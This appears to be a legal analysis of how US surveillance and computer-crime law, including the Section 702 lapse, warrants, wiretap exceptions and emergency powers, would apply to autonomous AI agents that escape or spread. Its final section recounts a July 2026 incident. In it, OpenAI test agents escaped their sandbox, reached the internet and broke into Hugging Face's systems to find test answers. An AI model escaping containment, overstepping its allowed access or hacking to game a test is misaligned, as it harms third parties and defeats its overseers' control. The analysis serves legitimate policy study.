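The government has publicly acknowledged certifications on four subjects: foreign governments and related entities, international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, illicit drugs. Case A fits the first. In Case B, a reasonable suspicion that a foreign intelligence service was involved might support some collection at first, but the case fits none of the four once investigators know that the model escaped by accident. Case C would fit only if the AI were involved in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or drugs.

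The argument that "related entities" in the first subject could cover an AI is unconvincing if no government has anything to do with the AI, since it would be unclear what the AI was related to. However, the full certifications are secret and may define the category more widely than its title suggests.

The drugs certification shows how the government could have added a subject. The court approved it on 9 April 2025, almost a year after Congress added drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence information. The court had already renewed the other certifications on 18 March, so a new subject did not have to wait for the annual renewal. An AI certification might not have needed a change to the definition first, because the words "foreign territory" are probably broad enough. The government would still have needed the court's approval, which it could have sought only while Section 702 was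 in force.

Nobody outside the government can be sure that there are still only four certifications. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the government in April to publish the court's March 2026 order within 15 days. It had not done so by early December. An official with the necessary clearance should therefore read the current certifications before concluding that none covers an autonomous AI.

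### What the repeal left in place

The lapse ended all of Title VII of FISA, which contained Section 702 and the rules on targeting Americans abroad. A transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the FISA court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection would end around 17 March 2027. Until then, agencies can presumably still add targets within the approved subjects. For example, if a foreign intelligence service's AI opened an account with an American provider, the NSA could start collecting from it without a new court order.

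Companies may be less willing to cooperate after the lapse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that some might stop complying and argue that the government could no longer compel them. That argument would probably fail. The transition clause preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, and the FISA Court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey a directive after the temporary law that preceded Section 702 had expired. The court held that the directive was still valid and that the court could still enforce it.

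The repeal also removed a protection for Americans overseas. Section 704 required the government to get a court order to target a US person abroad, even if it collected abroad. Executive Order 12333 still requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, but no judge reviews that finding. The change could matter in Case B if some of the developer's American engineers work overseas, though the Attorney General would seldom have grounds to treat them as foreign agents.

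After March 2027, the government will generally need individual FISA orders for collection inside the United States. It was in a similar position in 2007, when the FISA Court began to insist on deciding for itself whether each target had terrorist links. The Bush administration complained that individual orders took "considerable resources" and had created an "intelligence gap". Congress passed the temporary law in August of that year. The same change would cause delay and more paperwork in Case A, while in most versions of Case C the government would be unable to get an order.

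### Adding a new subject during the lapse

The government probably cannot certify a new subject while Section 702 is repealed. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions a new certification as a possibility to watch for before March, but does not identify a surviving power to make one. The transition clause preserves what officials had already issued and does not mention new authorisations. Congress would have had little reason to set an expiry date if officials could keep renewing the programme after it.

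The best contrary argument is that the power to amend certifications survives the lapse, because Title VII still applies to authorisations that remain in effect. Section 702 let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence amend a certification at any time, even after the court had finished reviewing it, if they sent the amendment to the court within seven days.

That argument might support a small correction, such as a better method of checking where software is running. But adding autonomous AI to a certification about foreign governments would in effect be a new authorisation. The 2008 ruling does not cover such an addition, because it concerned the enforcement of a directive that the government had issued before the law expired. Even if the court accepted the amendment, the new subject would presumably expire with the rest of the certification in March. The government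 might do better to prepare an application that it could file as soon as Congress restored the section.

### Renewal through the defence bill

Supporters of renewal want to pass it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress normally treats as essential. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702.

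Opponents of renewing Section 702 want changes first, above all a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages in the collected data. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of its defence bill on 8 December, but the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by 9 December, when Common Dreams' *Incoming House Democrats Oppose Lame-Duck Extension of Spying Powers* (2026) reported that 31 incoming members opposed including a renewal in any must-pass bill.

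A simple extension, such as the one in H.R. 8035, would restore the power to propose new certifications, though it would not mention AI. A rival bill, S. 3893, would add a warrant requirement and narrow the definition of a provider. The narrower definition could exempt some data centres from directives, including ones where an AI had rented a server.

### Collection outside the country under Executive Order 12333

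The NSA can still intercept many foreign communications from outside the United States without a court order. Most of this collection falls outside FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, so Executive Order 12333 governs it. The NSA could tap a cable abroad to read traffic between copies of the AI in Germany and Brazil. It could also collect what the German copy sent to Ohio, unless the agency was intentionally targeting a particular, known American in the United States. The order does not require the target to be a person, a foreign power or a foreign power's agent.

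It does require a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose, so the weakness in the NSA's mandate remains if an American model has merely spread to foreign servers.

A second presidential order, Executive Order 14086 of 2022, lists twelve objectives for which agencies may collect signals intelligence. One is protection against cyber threats "created or exploited by" a foreign government, organisation or person. This would cover a dangerous model from a foreign laboratory, even if nobody was directing the model, but would not obviously cover an American model that had escaped by accident. Officials should check that the order is still in force before relying on it.

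Another objective is more promising for Case C because it allows agencies to assess "transnational threats that impact global security", such as public health risks and climate change. Neither example requires a human enemy, so an AI spreading across several countries would seem to qualify. The President can also add objectives for new threats. But the information must still meet Executive Order 12333's definition of foreign intelligence. The 2022 order also doesn't permit bulk collection for this objective, so the NSA would have to target particular accounts, servers or other identifiers.

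Collection abroad also has practical limits. The NSA cannot use Executive Order 12333 to compel an American company to hand over messages, and traffic from a foreign cable may be unreadable if the copies encrypt it. Breaking into a foreign host machine might let analysts read the instructions before the AI encrypts them. But they would first have to find the machine, and they would then be searching a stranger's property, possibly in an allied country.

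### Filling the gap by presidential order

On 6 June 2026, six days before the lapse, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose, find other ways to collect on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order "to remedy the gap". On 12 June President Trump said he was considering an order, according to California Insider. No such order appears to be public.

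The first two requests may be more useful for an autonomous AI. An official could apply them now by listing the AI-related accounts that agencies are watching under Section 702 and working out which ones the agencies could still follow from abroad after March. A new order could add autonomous AI to the permitted objectives, direct the NSA to give it priority, and amend Executive Order 12333's definition of foreign intelligence.

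A presidential order recreating Section 702 inside the United States would conflict with FISA. The Act makes its own procedures and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance, unless Congress expressly authorises another. A President might claim a constitutional power to act anyway, as the Bush administration did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the press revealed the resulting surveillance programme in 2005, the administration went to the FISA Court for approval, and the telephone companies that had helped faced lawsuits until Congress gave them immunity in 2008. A cloud company would therefore have good reason to demand a court order before handing over an AI's messages.

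## Using criminal warrants, wiretap orders and the consent of computer owners

A cloud company that insists on a court order will accept one from an ordinary criminal case. Criminal surveillance has an advantage over FISA because the government needs to identify a crime rather than a foreign power. But federal crimes are committed by people and companies, so an investigator has to ask whether an intrusion that nobody intended is a crime.

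### Who commits the crime when an AI breaks in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits seven categories of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. Two of them fit most intrusions by an AI. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The other is causing damage, which the U.S. Code defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. The damage offence has three versions:

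- knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage; and
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even by accident.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "person" more broadly than the Wiretap Act does, because its definition ends with "legal or other entity". The broader definition does not make an AI an offender, because the offences apply to "whoever" commits them and each requires intent or knowledge. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI causes an intrusion, so lawyers have looked for a human or a company to hold responsible.

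The simplest theory is that the AI is a tool. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, argues that when a user tells an agent to hack somebody, the relevant intent is the user's. That covers Case A, where officers of a foreign intelligence service set the goal. The officers would probably be guilty even if the agent chose the victims, because they intended it to break into somebody's computers.

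The law is less certain when a user gives an agent a vague goal and the agent breaks into a computer to achieve it. The advisory suggests that a prosecutor might rely on wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to defendants who believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer that noticed its agents attacking strangers' computers and stopped reading the logs might meet this test, but one that was merely careless would not.

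A civil court has applied the Act to an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission and shopped for them. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, largely because Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own permission, but the injunction is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird note that the judge did not focus on whether a human had directed each visit. The case offers little guidance for Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer, because Perplexity wanted its product to enter the accounts.

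Recklessness is the legal theory most often raised against such a developer. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards and tests a model's hacking skills on a system connected to outside networks. They cite two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent by a carmaker whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system.

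Neither precedent quite fits an escape. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, though neither intended the damage. The Act's recklessness offence likewise requires intentional access, but recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI had tried to contain its models before the July 2026 intrusion, so a prosecutor would still need evidence that somebody intended them to enter another company's servers.

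Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* doubts that the July test was criminally reckless, because developers routinely remove guardrails to measure what a model can do. It also considers whether the models themselves could have had intent, citing a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. On that view, the models intended to enter the servers, but a court has no way to punish them.

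A prosecutor also can't easily attribute the models' intent to the company. An article on the legal website Mondaq quotes an appeals court as saying that a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". If no employee intended the access, the company probably did not commit the offence. Convicting a manager who neither ordered the intrusion nor knew about it would also raise constitutional objections. These arguments against liability seem stronger than the recklessness theory when the escape is the first and was unexpected.

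Executive Order 14409 does not settle the argument. Its prosecution clause covers identity fraud and wire fraud as well as hacking, and mentions using AI agents to take data that someone later uses unlawfully. A President cannot expand a criminal statute by order, and Alston & Bird agrees that the clause leaves the Act's scope unchanged. The clause may still help an FBI agent interest a prosecutor in a case, which matters because government lawyers must apply for some of the orders described below. It does not help in Case C, where copies run without an operator to prosecute.

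### Probable cause when the offender is unknown

An investigator can ask for a warrant without resolving these arguments. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that probable cause does not require proof that something is "more likely true than false". Agents who think an AI intruder is probably acting alone may therefore have probable cause if there is a fair chance that a person sent it. That chance usually exists early in an investigation, because people have been behind almost all known intrusions.

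In Case C, people may have committed crimes even if nobody directs the copies now. Somebody may have stolen the model or released it on purpose, and logs on the host machines could help identify that person. Others may be knowingly helping the copies for money. A search for evidence of these crimes would also reveal much of what the AI is doing now. But the justification for searching each machine weakens as the copies spread. A machine that got its copy from another hijacked machine, twenty steps from the first, is unlikely to hold evidence about the original release.

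Officers who seek a warrant on the theory that a human committed the crime cannot leave out evidence against that theory. *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets a defendant challenge a warrant that rests on deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and lower courts have extended the rule to omissions of important facts. The officer's sworn statement should disclose any evidence that the AI has no operator and explain why a human offender is still possible.

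### Search warrants for machines

Of the tools for criminal investigation, a search warrant depends least on who or what the target is. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may search the premises of people they do not suspect. Demonstrators had injured nine police officers at a hospital. The police could identify only two of the attackers, so they got a warrant to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs. The Court said that warrants "are not directed at persons" and that police often need them before they know who all the offenders are. It also worried that evidence might disappear while officers waited for an answer to a subpoena. That risk is greater with a computer hosting an AI, because the AI could erase its copy in seconds.

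Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* governs federal search warrants, which allow officers to seize evidence of a crime, the proceeds of crime and property used to commit one. A copy of an AI on a hijacked server could be evidence of the intrusion, and the FBI could duplicate it along with its logs and instructions. However, a search under a warrant usually captures only what is on the server at that time. Officers normally have 14 days to carry out the search, and they need other authority to monitor what the AI does afterwards.

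A judge can normally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district, which was a problem when investigators could not tell where a computer was. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) describes a proposed amendment to the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* that took effect in December 2016. A magistrate judge can now authorise a remote search of computers inside or outside the district if somebody has concealed a computer's location "through technological means", or if the FBI is investigating a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's damage provisions and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

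Both provisions could apply to an autonomous AI. The first solves the problem of which district's judge the FBI should ask when a copy hides behind a relay. The second would let one judge authorise searches of host machines across the country. The government would have to argue that an unwanted copy impairs a machine's integrity, which is easy if the copy changes the owner's files or settings but harder if it only uses spare computing power. The second provision also refers to a "violation", so it is harder to use if nobody could have committed one.

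The advisory committee's note to *Rule 41. Search and Seizure* (2016) leaves it to the courts to decide how specific a warrant's description must be under the Constitution. Describing the machines by their contact with a known control server would again be safer than describing them by the model they run. Officers must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. A judge can let them delay this, which they may want to do if the AI can read the owner's email.

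The rule does not give American judges power over computers in Germany or Brazil. A magistrate judge may authorise a search of a machine whose location is hidden, but agents who learn that it is in Germany will generally need that country's help or consent. A search warrant can therefore cover only some of the copies in Case C.

### Stored data and traffic records

Many of the AI's traces will be in the accounts it used, and service providers can hand over that data without a search of the host machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* divides the Electronic Communications Privacy Act into three parts, which cover interception, stored communications, and devices that record who contacts whom. The Stored Communications Act sets three main levels of proof for obtaining data held by providers.

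The FBI should get a warrant for the content of messages and files. The statute allows weaker orders for some older messages, but an appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email. To order the disclosure of detailed account records, a judge must find specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation". A subpoena is enough for basic details such as the subscriber's name, connection times, assigned internet addresses and method of payment. An AI that opened the account may have invented the name, but the payment and connection details may still provide leads.

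None of these tests requires the government to identify an offender. The FBI can also tell a provider to preserve existing data for 90 days, and renew the request once, while it seeks an order. Since 2018, providers under American jurisdiction have had to produce data they control even if the servers are abroad. That rule partly makes up for the lapse of Section 702. If a copy of the AI in São Paulo stores its files with an American cloud company, the FBI may be able to get them with a criminal warrant, without having to call the AI a foreign power.

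The Stored Communications Act covers only service providers, so agents cannot use it to get data from a private person's hijacked television box. They may not need it for a developer's own test logs, which are ordinary business records that a grand jury can usually subpoena.

Agents can use the criminal version of the pen register order to follow an AI's connections as they happen. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, a government lawyer must certify that the information is likely to be "relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation". The judge does not weigh the evidence behind the certification. The order lasts up to 60 days, can be renewed, and can bind every American provider along a message's route. It names the suspect only if the government knows who that is. It must specify an address or another identifier, so agents may need a new order when a copy of the AI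 changes its address.

This is probably the criminal order best suited to Case C. Agents could use it to map the AI's servers, as they could under FISA, and would need only an open criminal investigation. But as that investigation ruled out human suspects, a careful lawyer would become less willing to sign the certification.

### Wiretap orders

Agents need a wiretap order to read the messages in transit, which is much harder to get. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they must show probable cause that an individual is involved in a crime and that the interception will capture communications about it. They must also show that the account or line is connected to the offence or the suspect, and that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous.

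The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, a checklist for prosecutors, says that a senior department official must authorise an application for a wiretap order, which must go to a district or appeals court judge. Prosecutors can seek to intercept electronic communications for any federal felony, but can seek telephone wiretaps only for offences on a list.

That felony requirement excludes some computer crimes. Unauthorised access to obtain information is normally a misdemeanour for a first offender. It becomes a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong. Causing damage recklessly can be a felony if it costs victims at least $5,000 in a year or affects ten computers, thresholds that a spreading AI would soon pass. The version of the offence that covers accidental damage has the easiest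 mental state to prove, but it is a misdemeanour for a first offender and so cannot support a wiretap.

In *United States v. Kahn* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a wiretap order that named a suspected bookmaker and "others as yet unknown". Agents had recorded his wife discussing the business. The Court held that the government had to name her only if it already had probable cause to believe that she was committing the offence. An application in Case B or C could likewise refer to unknown persons. It would still need probable cause that at least one such person existed, and an AI could not be one of the "others as yet unknown" because it is not an individual.

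The order's other conditions also fit poorly. A "roving" wiretap lets agents follow a suspect who keeps changing accounts, but the application must identify the person believed to be committing the offence. That rules it out in Case C, where agents would need it most. In Case A, agents might know which foreign officer is in charge, but the order would apply only while that officer was reasonably likely to be near the device transmitting the messages. The officer may be thousands of miles from the American server that the AI is using.

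A wiretap order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can extend it if agents show again that they meet all the requirements. Agents must avoid recording unrelated conversations. If the messages are in code or a foreign language and no expert is reasonably available, agents can record them first and sort them afterwards. The government could try to use this exception for unreadable exchanges between copies of an AI, although Congress presumably expected that an expert would eventually be able to read the messages.

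The table compares the main criminal orders.

| Order | What agents get | What the government must show | Does it need an offender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | The contents of a machine when agents search it | Probable cause that evidence of a crime is there | A crime, but no identified suspect |
| Stored-data warrant | Messages and files that a provider holds | Probable cause that evidence of a crime is there | A crime, but no identified suspect |
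| Order for account records | Detailed records without message content | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | No identified suspect |
| Pen register order | Addresses contacted, for up to 60 days at a time | A lawyer's certification of relevance to a criminal investigation | No identified suspect |
| Wiretap order | Messages in transit, for up to 30 days at a time | Probable cause that an individual is committing a felony, and a need for the wiretap | An individual, named only if known |

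### Owners who agree to surveillance

Agents may not need any of these orders if the owner of a host machine cooperates. A company can let the FBI search the company's servers, and an intruding AI has no recognised right to object. In Case B the victims will often be eager to help. Consent is less practical in Case C if thousands of households own the machines and most don't know that a copy is there.

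Owning a computer does not automatically give someone the right to intercept everything that passes through it. The Wiretap Act forbids interception unless an exception applies. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) contains three exceptions that matter here.

The first exception protects communications providers. Their staff may intercept and disclose messages when this is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. A hosting company can therefore record an AI's traffic on its own network and show the FBI what it found. The exception does not depend on who the intruder is, so it applies even in Case C. But the company must be protecting itself. If the FBI directs the monitoring for its own purposes, a court may treat the staff as government agents and require separate authority. The exception also does not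 cover the owner of a smart oven, who provides no communications service.

Another exception applies when a party to a communication consents. If an AI sends commands to a company's server, the company can argue that it is a party to the exchange and invite the FBI to listen. That argument is reasonable when the server receives and answers the commands, but much weaker when one copy of the AI uses the server only to relay a message to another copy, because the company is then carrying a conversation between others. The AI's own consent would count only if the AI is a party, which is disputed.

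### Whether an AI can be a "computer trespasser"

Congress added the third exception in 2001 to deal with hackers who pass through a victim's system. It lets officers intercept a "computer trespasser's" communications to, through or from a computer without going to a judge. The officers must meet four conditions:

- The computer's owner or operator authorises the interception.
- The officers are lawfully engaged in an investigation.
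- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the communications will be relevant to it.
- They acquire only communications to or from the trespasser.

The computer trespasser exception to the Wiretap Act would be very useful against an autonomous AI. It covers messages that only pass through the machine. Unlike a wiretap order, it has no 30-day limit and does not require a felony or proof that other methods have failed. The requirement to intercept only the trespasser's communications could be difficult to meet on a busy server, where agents would have to separate the AI's traffic from everyone else's.

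The main obstacle is that the U.S. Code defines a computer trespasser as "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization", and an AI does not fit the Wiretap Act's list of persons, as explained in the discussion of personhood. On a literal reading, officers could use the exception to intercept a human intruder's messages but not identical messages from software acting alone.

A government lawyer could object that this result is absurd because Congress wanted to help victims of intrusions, and software without an operator has a weaker claim to privacy than a human hacker. But a judge would have good reason to leave the correction to Congress. Congress introduced its list of persons with the word "means", which normally indicates that the list is complete. The clause is also an exception to a criminal prohibition that protects everyone who communicates with the target, including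 people deceived by an AI's fake profile.

The exception may still apply when a person or company is responsible for the access. In Case A, the foreign officers are accessing the victim's computer through their agent. In Case B, the developer's software entered the victim's server without permission. The developer may be a trespasser even if nobody at the company committed a crime, because a corporation is a person and the definition doesn't mention intent. The opposing argument is that a developer does not "access" a server when its model enters one against instructions. That reading is also plausible, and no court has chosen between the two.

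Even if the developer qualifies, the definition excludes anyone the owner knows to have "an existing contractual relationship" for access to any part of the computer. Many AI companies have ordinary accounts with one another. A victim that discovered the intruder came from one of its customers might have to stop relying on the exception, even though the customer's contract did not permit the intrusion.

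Investigators often will not know at first whether a human is involved. The Wiretap Act gives a complete defence against lawsuits and prosecutions to anyone who decides in good faith that the trespasser clause permits an interception. This defence offers reasonable protection in the first days of an intrusion but becomes less reliable once investigators believe that the AI is acting alone, so they should seek a court order early or rely on another exception where they can.

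### Sharing information about the threat

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 avoids the question of personhood because it defines a cybersecurity threat as an action. The definition covers any action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security or availability of a system or its data. It does not mention the actor's identity, nationality or state of mind, so it applies to an AI that steals passwords as it would to a human hacker.

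The Act lets private companies monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other organisations' systems with written consent. They can share technical details of threats with each other and the government, and are protected from many lawsuits if they follow the rules. Before sharing, they must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The government may use what it receives to identify a threat's source, investigate hacking crimes or prevent death and serious injury, among other purposes.

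For Case C, this could be the easiest way to map the whole group. Each company sees only the copies on its own network, but their combined reports might reveal common control servers or the order in which machines were taken over. However, reporting under the Act is voluntary, and the Act does not let the government tap a company's network. Companies may take defensive measures on their own systems, but the Act does not let them break into someone else's server to look for the AI.

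Officials also have to check whether the Act is in force. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November, and extended it in early 2026 until 30 September 2026. Unless Congress renews it again, companies cannot rely on its protection for monitoring and sharing after that date. They could still use the Wiretap Act's exceptions, and providers could disclose stored data to protect their own property. But those rules are narrower, and a company's lawyers may take longer to approve each disclosure.

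### Remote operations against malware

The closest practical experience comes from operations in which the FBI obtained warrants to delete malware from other people's computers. In its announcements, the Justice Department describes three such operations that the remote-search rule made possible.

In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove malicious programs known as web shells from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hackers had installed the shells to keep access to the servers. The FBI copied each shell as evidence and then sent a command through the shell that made the server delete it. The agency did not patch the servers or remove any other malware, and it tried to notify the owners by email.

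The next operation targeted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to hide their activity. Under warrants from a Texas court, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of routers in December 2023 and blocked their contact with the devices controlling the botnet. When the Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024, it said the FBI had first tested the method on the relevant kinds of router and had not collected the content of anyone's communications. An owner who restarted a router would remove the block and leave the router open to reinfection.

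The PlugX operation lasted longer. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. PlugX was malware that, according to the department, a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government had used to steal information. French authorities and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to command infected machines to delete it. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, then notified owners through their internet providers.

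| Operation | Court approval | American machines | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers | Texas, April 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Copied and deleted web shells |
| KV botnet | Texas, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | Deleted malware and blocked control traffic |
| PlugX | Pennsylvania, nine warrants from August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Made the malware delete itself |

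These operations are good evidence that judges will authorise remote action on many innocent people's machines at once, even when the suspected hackers are abroad and unlikely to face trial. The owners did not have to consent or know in advance. A warrant application about an autonomous AI could identify host machines in the same way, by the software on them or the servers they contact.

Those operations are weaker precedents for surveillance, because the FBI was mainly trying to remove malware. An operation against another botnet, Joanap, was closer to monitoring. In January 2019 the Justice Department announced that the FBI and the Air Force had used a search warrant and a pen register order to map it. North Korean hackers had built Joanap so that infected computers communicated directly with one another, without a central control server. Investigators ran computers that imitated infected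 ones and collected the addresses of the others. A group of AI copies might be organised in a similar way, and investigators could use the same combination of orders to locate many of them without capturing their messages.

None of the operations targeted software that could change its own behaviour in response. The Exchange shells were at known file locations, and PlugX could be removed with a deletion command that investigators had tested beforehand. An AI might notice the first deletions, move to other machines or stop answering computers it did not recognise. Even the KV botnet's human operators reacted within days of the FBI's action. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, saw them trying to take over more devices.

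An adaptive AI would also make warrants harder to write and approve. Agents would have to describe a method that they might need to change halfway through, and a judge might reasonably refuse to approve in advance whatever commands turned out to work. Agents could file a new application each time the AI changed, but the PlugX warrants were spread over about five months, a schedule that depended on the target still being there for the next warrant.

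## Where time is lost: emergency powers and the July 2026 intrusion

Congress expected that officials would sometimes have no time to get a court order first, so several surveillance statutes let them start surveillance and apply afterwards. These clauses only postpone the application. Officials must already have the facts that an ordinary order would require, so an emergency does not make an AI a lawful target if it wasn't one before, even if it can erase its copy in seconds.

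### The emergency routes

FISA gives officials the longest grace period. The Attorney General can approve surveillance or a physical search without an order if the government needs foreign intelligence before it could get an order, even if nobody's life is in danger. The Attorney General must tell a FISA Court judge at the time, and the government must apply for an order within seven days. The Attorney General must also reasonably determine that "the factual basis for the issuance of an order" exists, which includes probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service runs the AI, investigators could start watching a server within hours. In Case C, where copies run without an operator, the seven days would not help, because the government would still have no foreign power to name in the application.

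If the guess is wrong and the judge refuses the order, the surveillance must stop. The government then generally cannot use what it learned about US persons without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm and the Attorney General approves. When an AI is working through hijacked American machines, information about US persons could be much of what agents collected.

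The criminal wiretap clause is stricter. An officer designated by the Attorney General or another senior official can start intercepting if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organised crime. The government must apply for an order within 48 hours and have grounds on which a judge could grant it. In law, a conspiracy is an agreement between persons, so hundreds of AI agents coordinating an attack may not qualify. The application would also have to show probable cause that an individual is committing a felony.

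The clause for criminal pen registers, which record the addresses a machine contacts, suits an AI intrusion better. Its triggers include an immediate threat to national security and "an ongoing attack on a protected computer" that amounts to a felony. A court must approve the device within 48 hours. An attack is a felony only if somebody had the necessary intent, but nobody can rule that out in the first days. The requirement that the attack still be going on is a more practical problem.

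The Stored Communications Act allows a service provider to give the government messages and records if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. The provider can refuse, and the government never has to apply to a court. This is the main exception to the rule that an emergency does not widen the range of permitted targets, because the provision applies regardless of who or what is causing the danger.

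Officers can also search without a warrant if they have probable cause and no time to get one, for example because evidence is about to disappear. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed this even when the officers' own lawful knock at the door had prompted the suspects to start destroying evidence. The FBI might make the same argument if an AI detected a lawful investigation and began deleting its files. A federal court in Seattle accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001). FBI agents had copied a suspected hacker's files from computers in Russia before an accomplice could delete them, and got a warrant before reading them. It would be sensible to follow the same procedure with a host machine.

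| Route | What triggers it | Time limit | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA surveillance or search | An urgent need for foreign intelligence | Apply within 7 days | A foreign power or its agent |
| Criminal wiretap | Danger to life, or certain conspiracies | Apply within 48 hours | An individual committing a felony |
| Criminal pen register | Danger to life, organised crime, a threat to national security, or an ongoing felony attack on a computer | Get an order within 48 hours | Relevance to a criminal investigation |
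| Disclosure by a provider | Danger of death or serious injury | None | A provider that is willing to disclose |
| Urgent search | Evidence about to disappear | Only while the urgency lasts | Probable cause |

Emergency powers may save very little time on an ordinary search warrant, because federal judges can issue warrants by telephone or email. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had returned emailed warrants in under 15 minutes. The emergency clauses save more time on wiretaps and FISA orders, whose applications are long and need senior approval, but those orders are the least suited to an AI with no human behind it.

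### How the July intrusion unfolded

These powers are useless until somebody notices the AI. In July 2026, noticing it took much longer than getting a court order normally does.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. Its technical report on the incident lists several warnings before the escape. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of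 an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight GMT on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and by 11 July they were inside its systems. That Saturday, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even an official with complete legal authority would have had to hear of the attack, get approval and set up the equipment in that time.

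The activity in Hugging Face's systems ended on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intruder. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. An open-weight Chinese model, running on Hugging Face's own machines, did the work in hours instead of days. The refusals probably caused only a short delay, but a victim without the hardware to run such a model could have lost much more time.

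By 16 July Hugging Face had told law enforcement, though it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff began stopping the tests without seeing any connection to Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face's login credentials turned up among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July.

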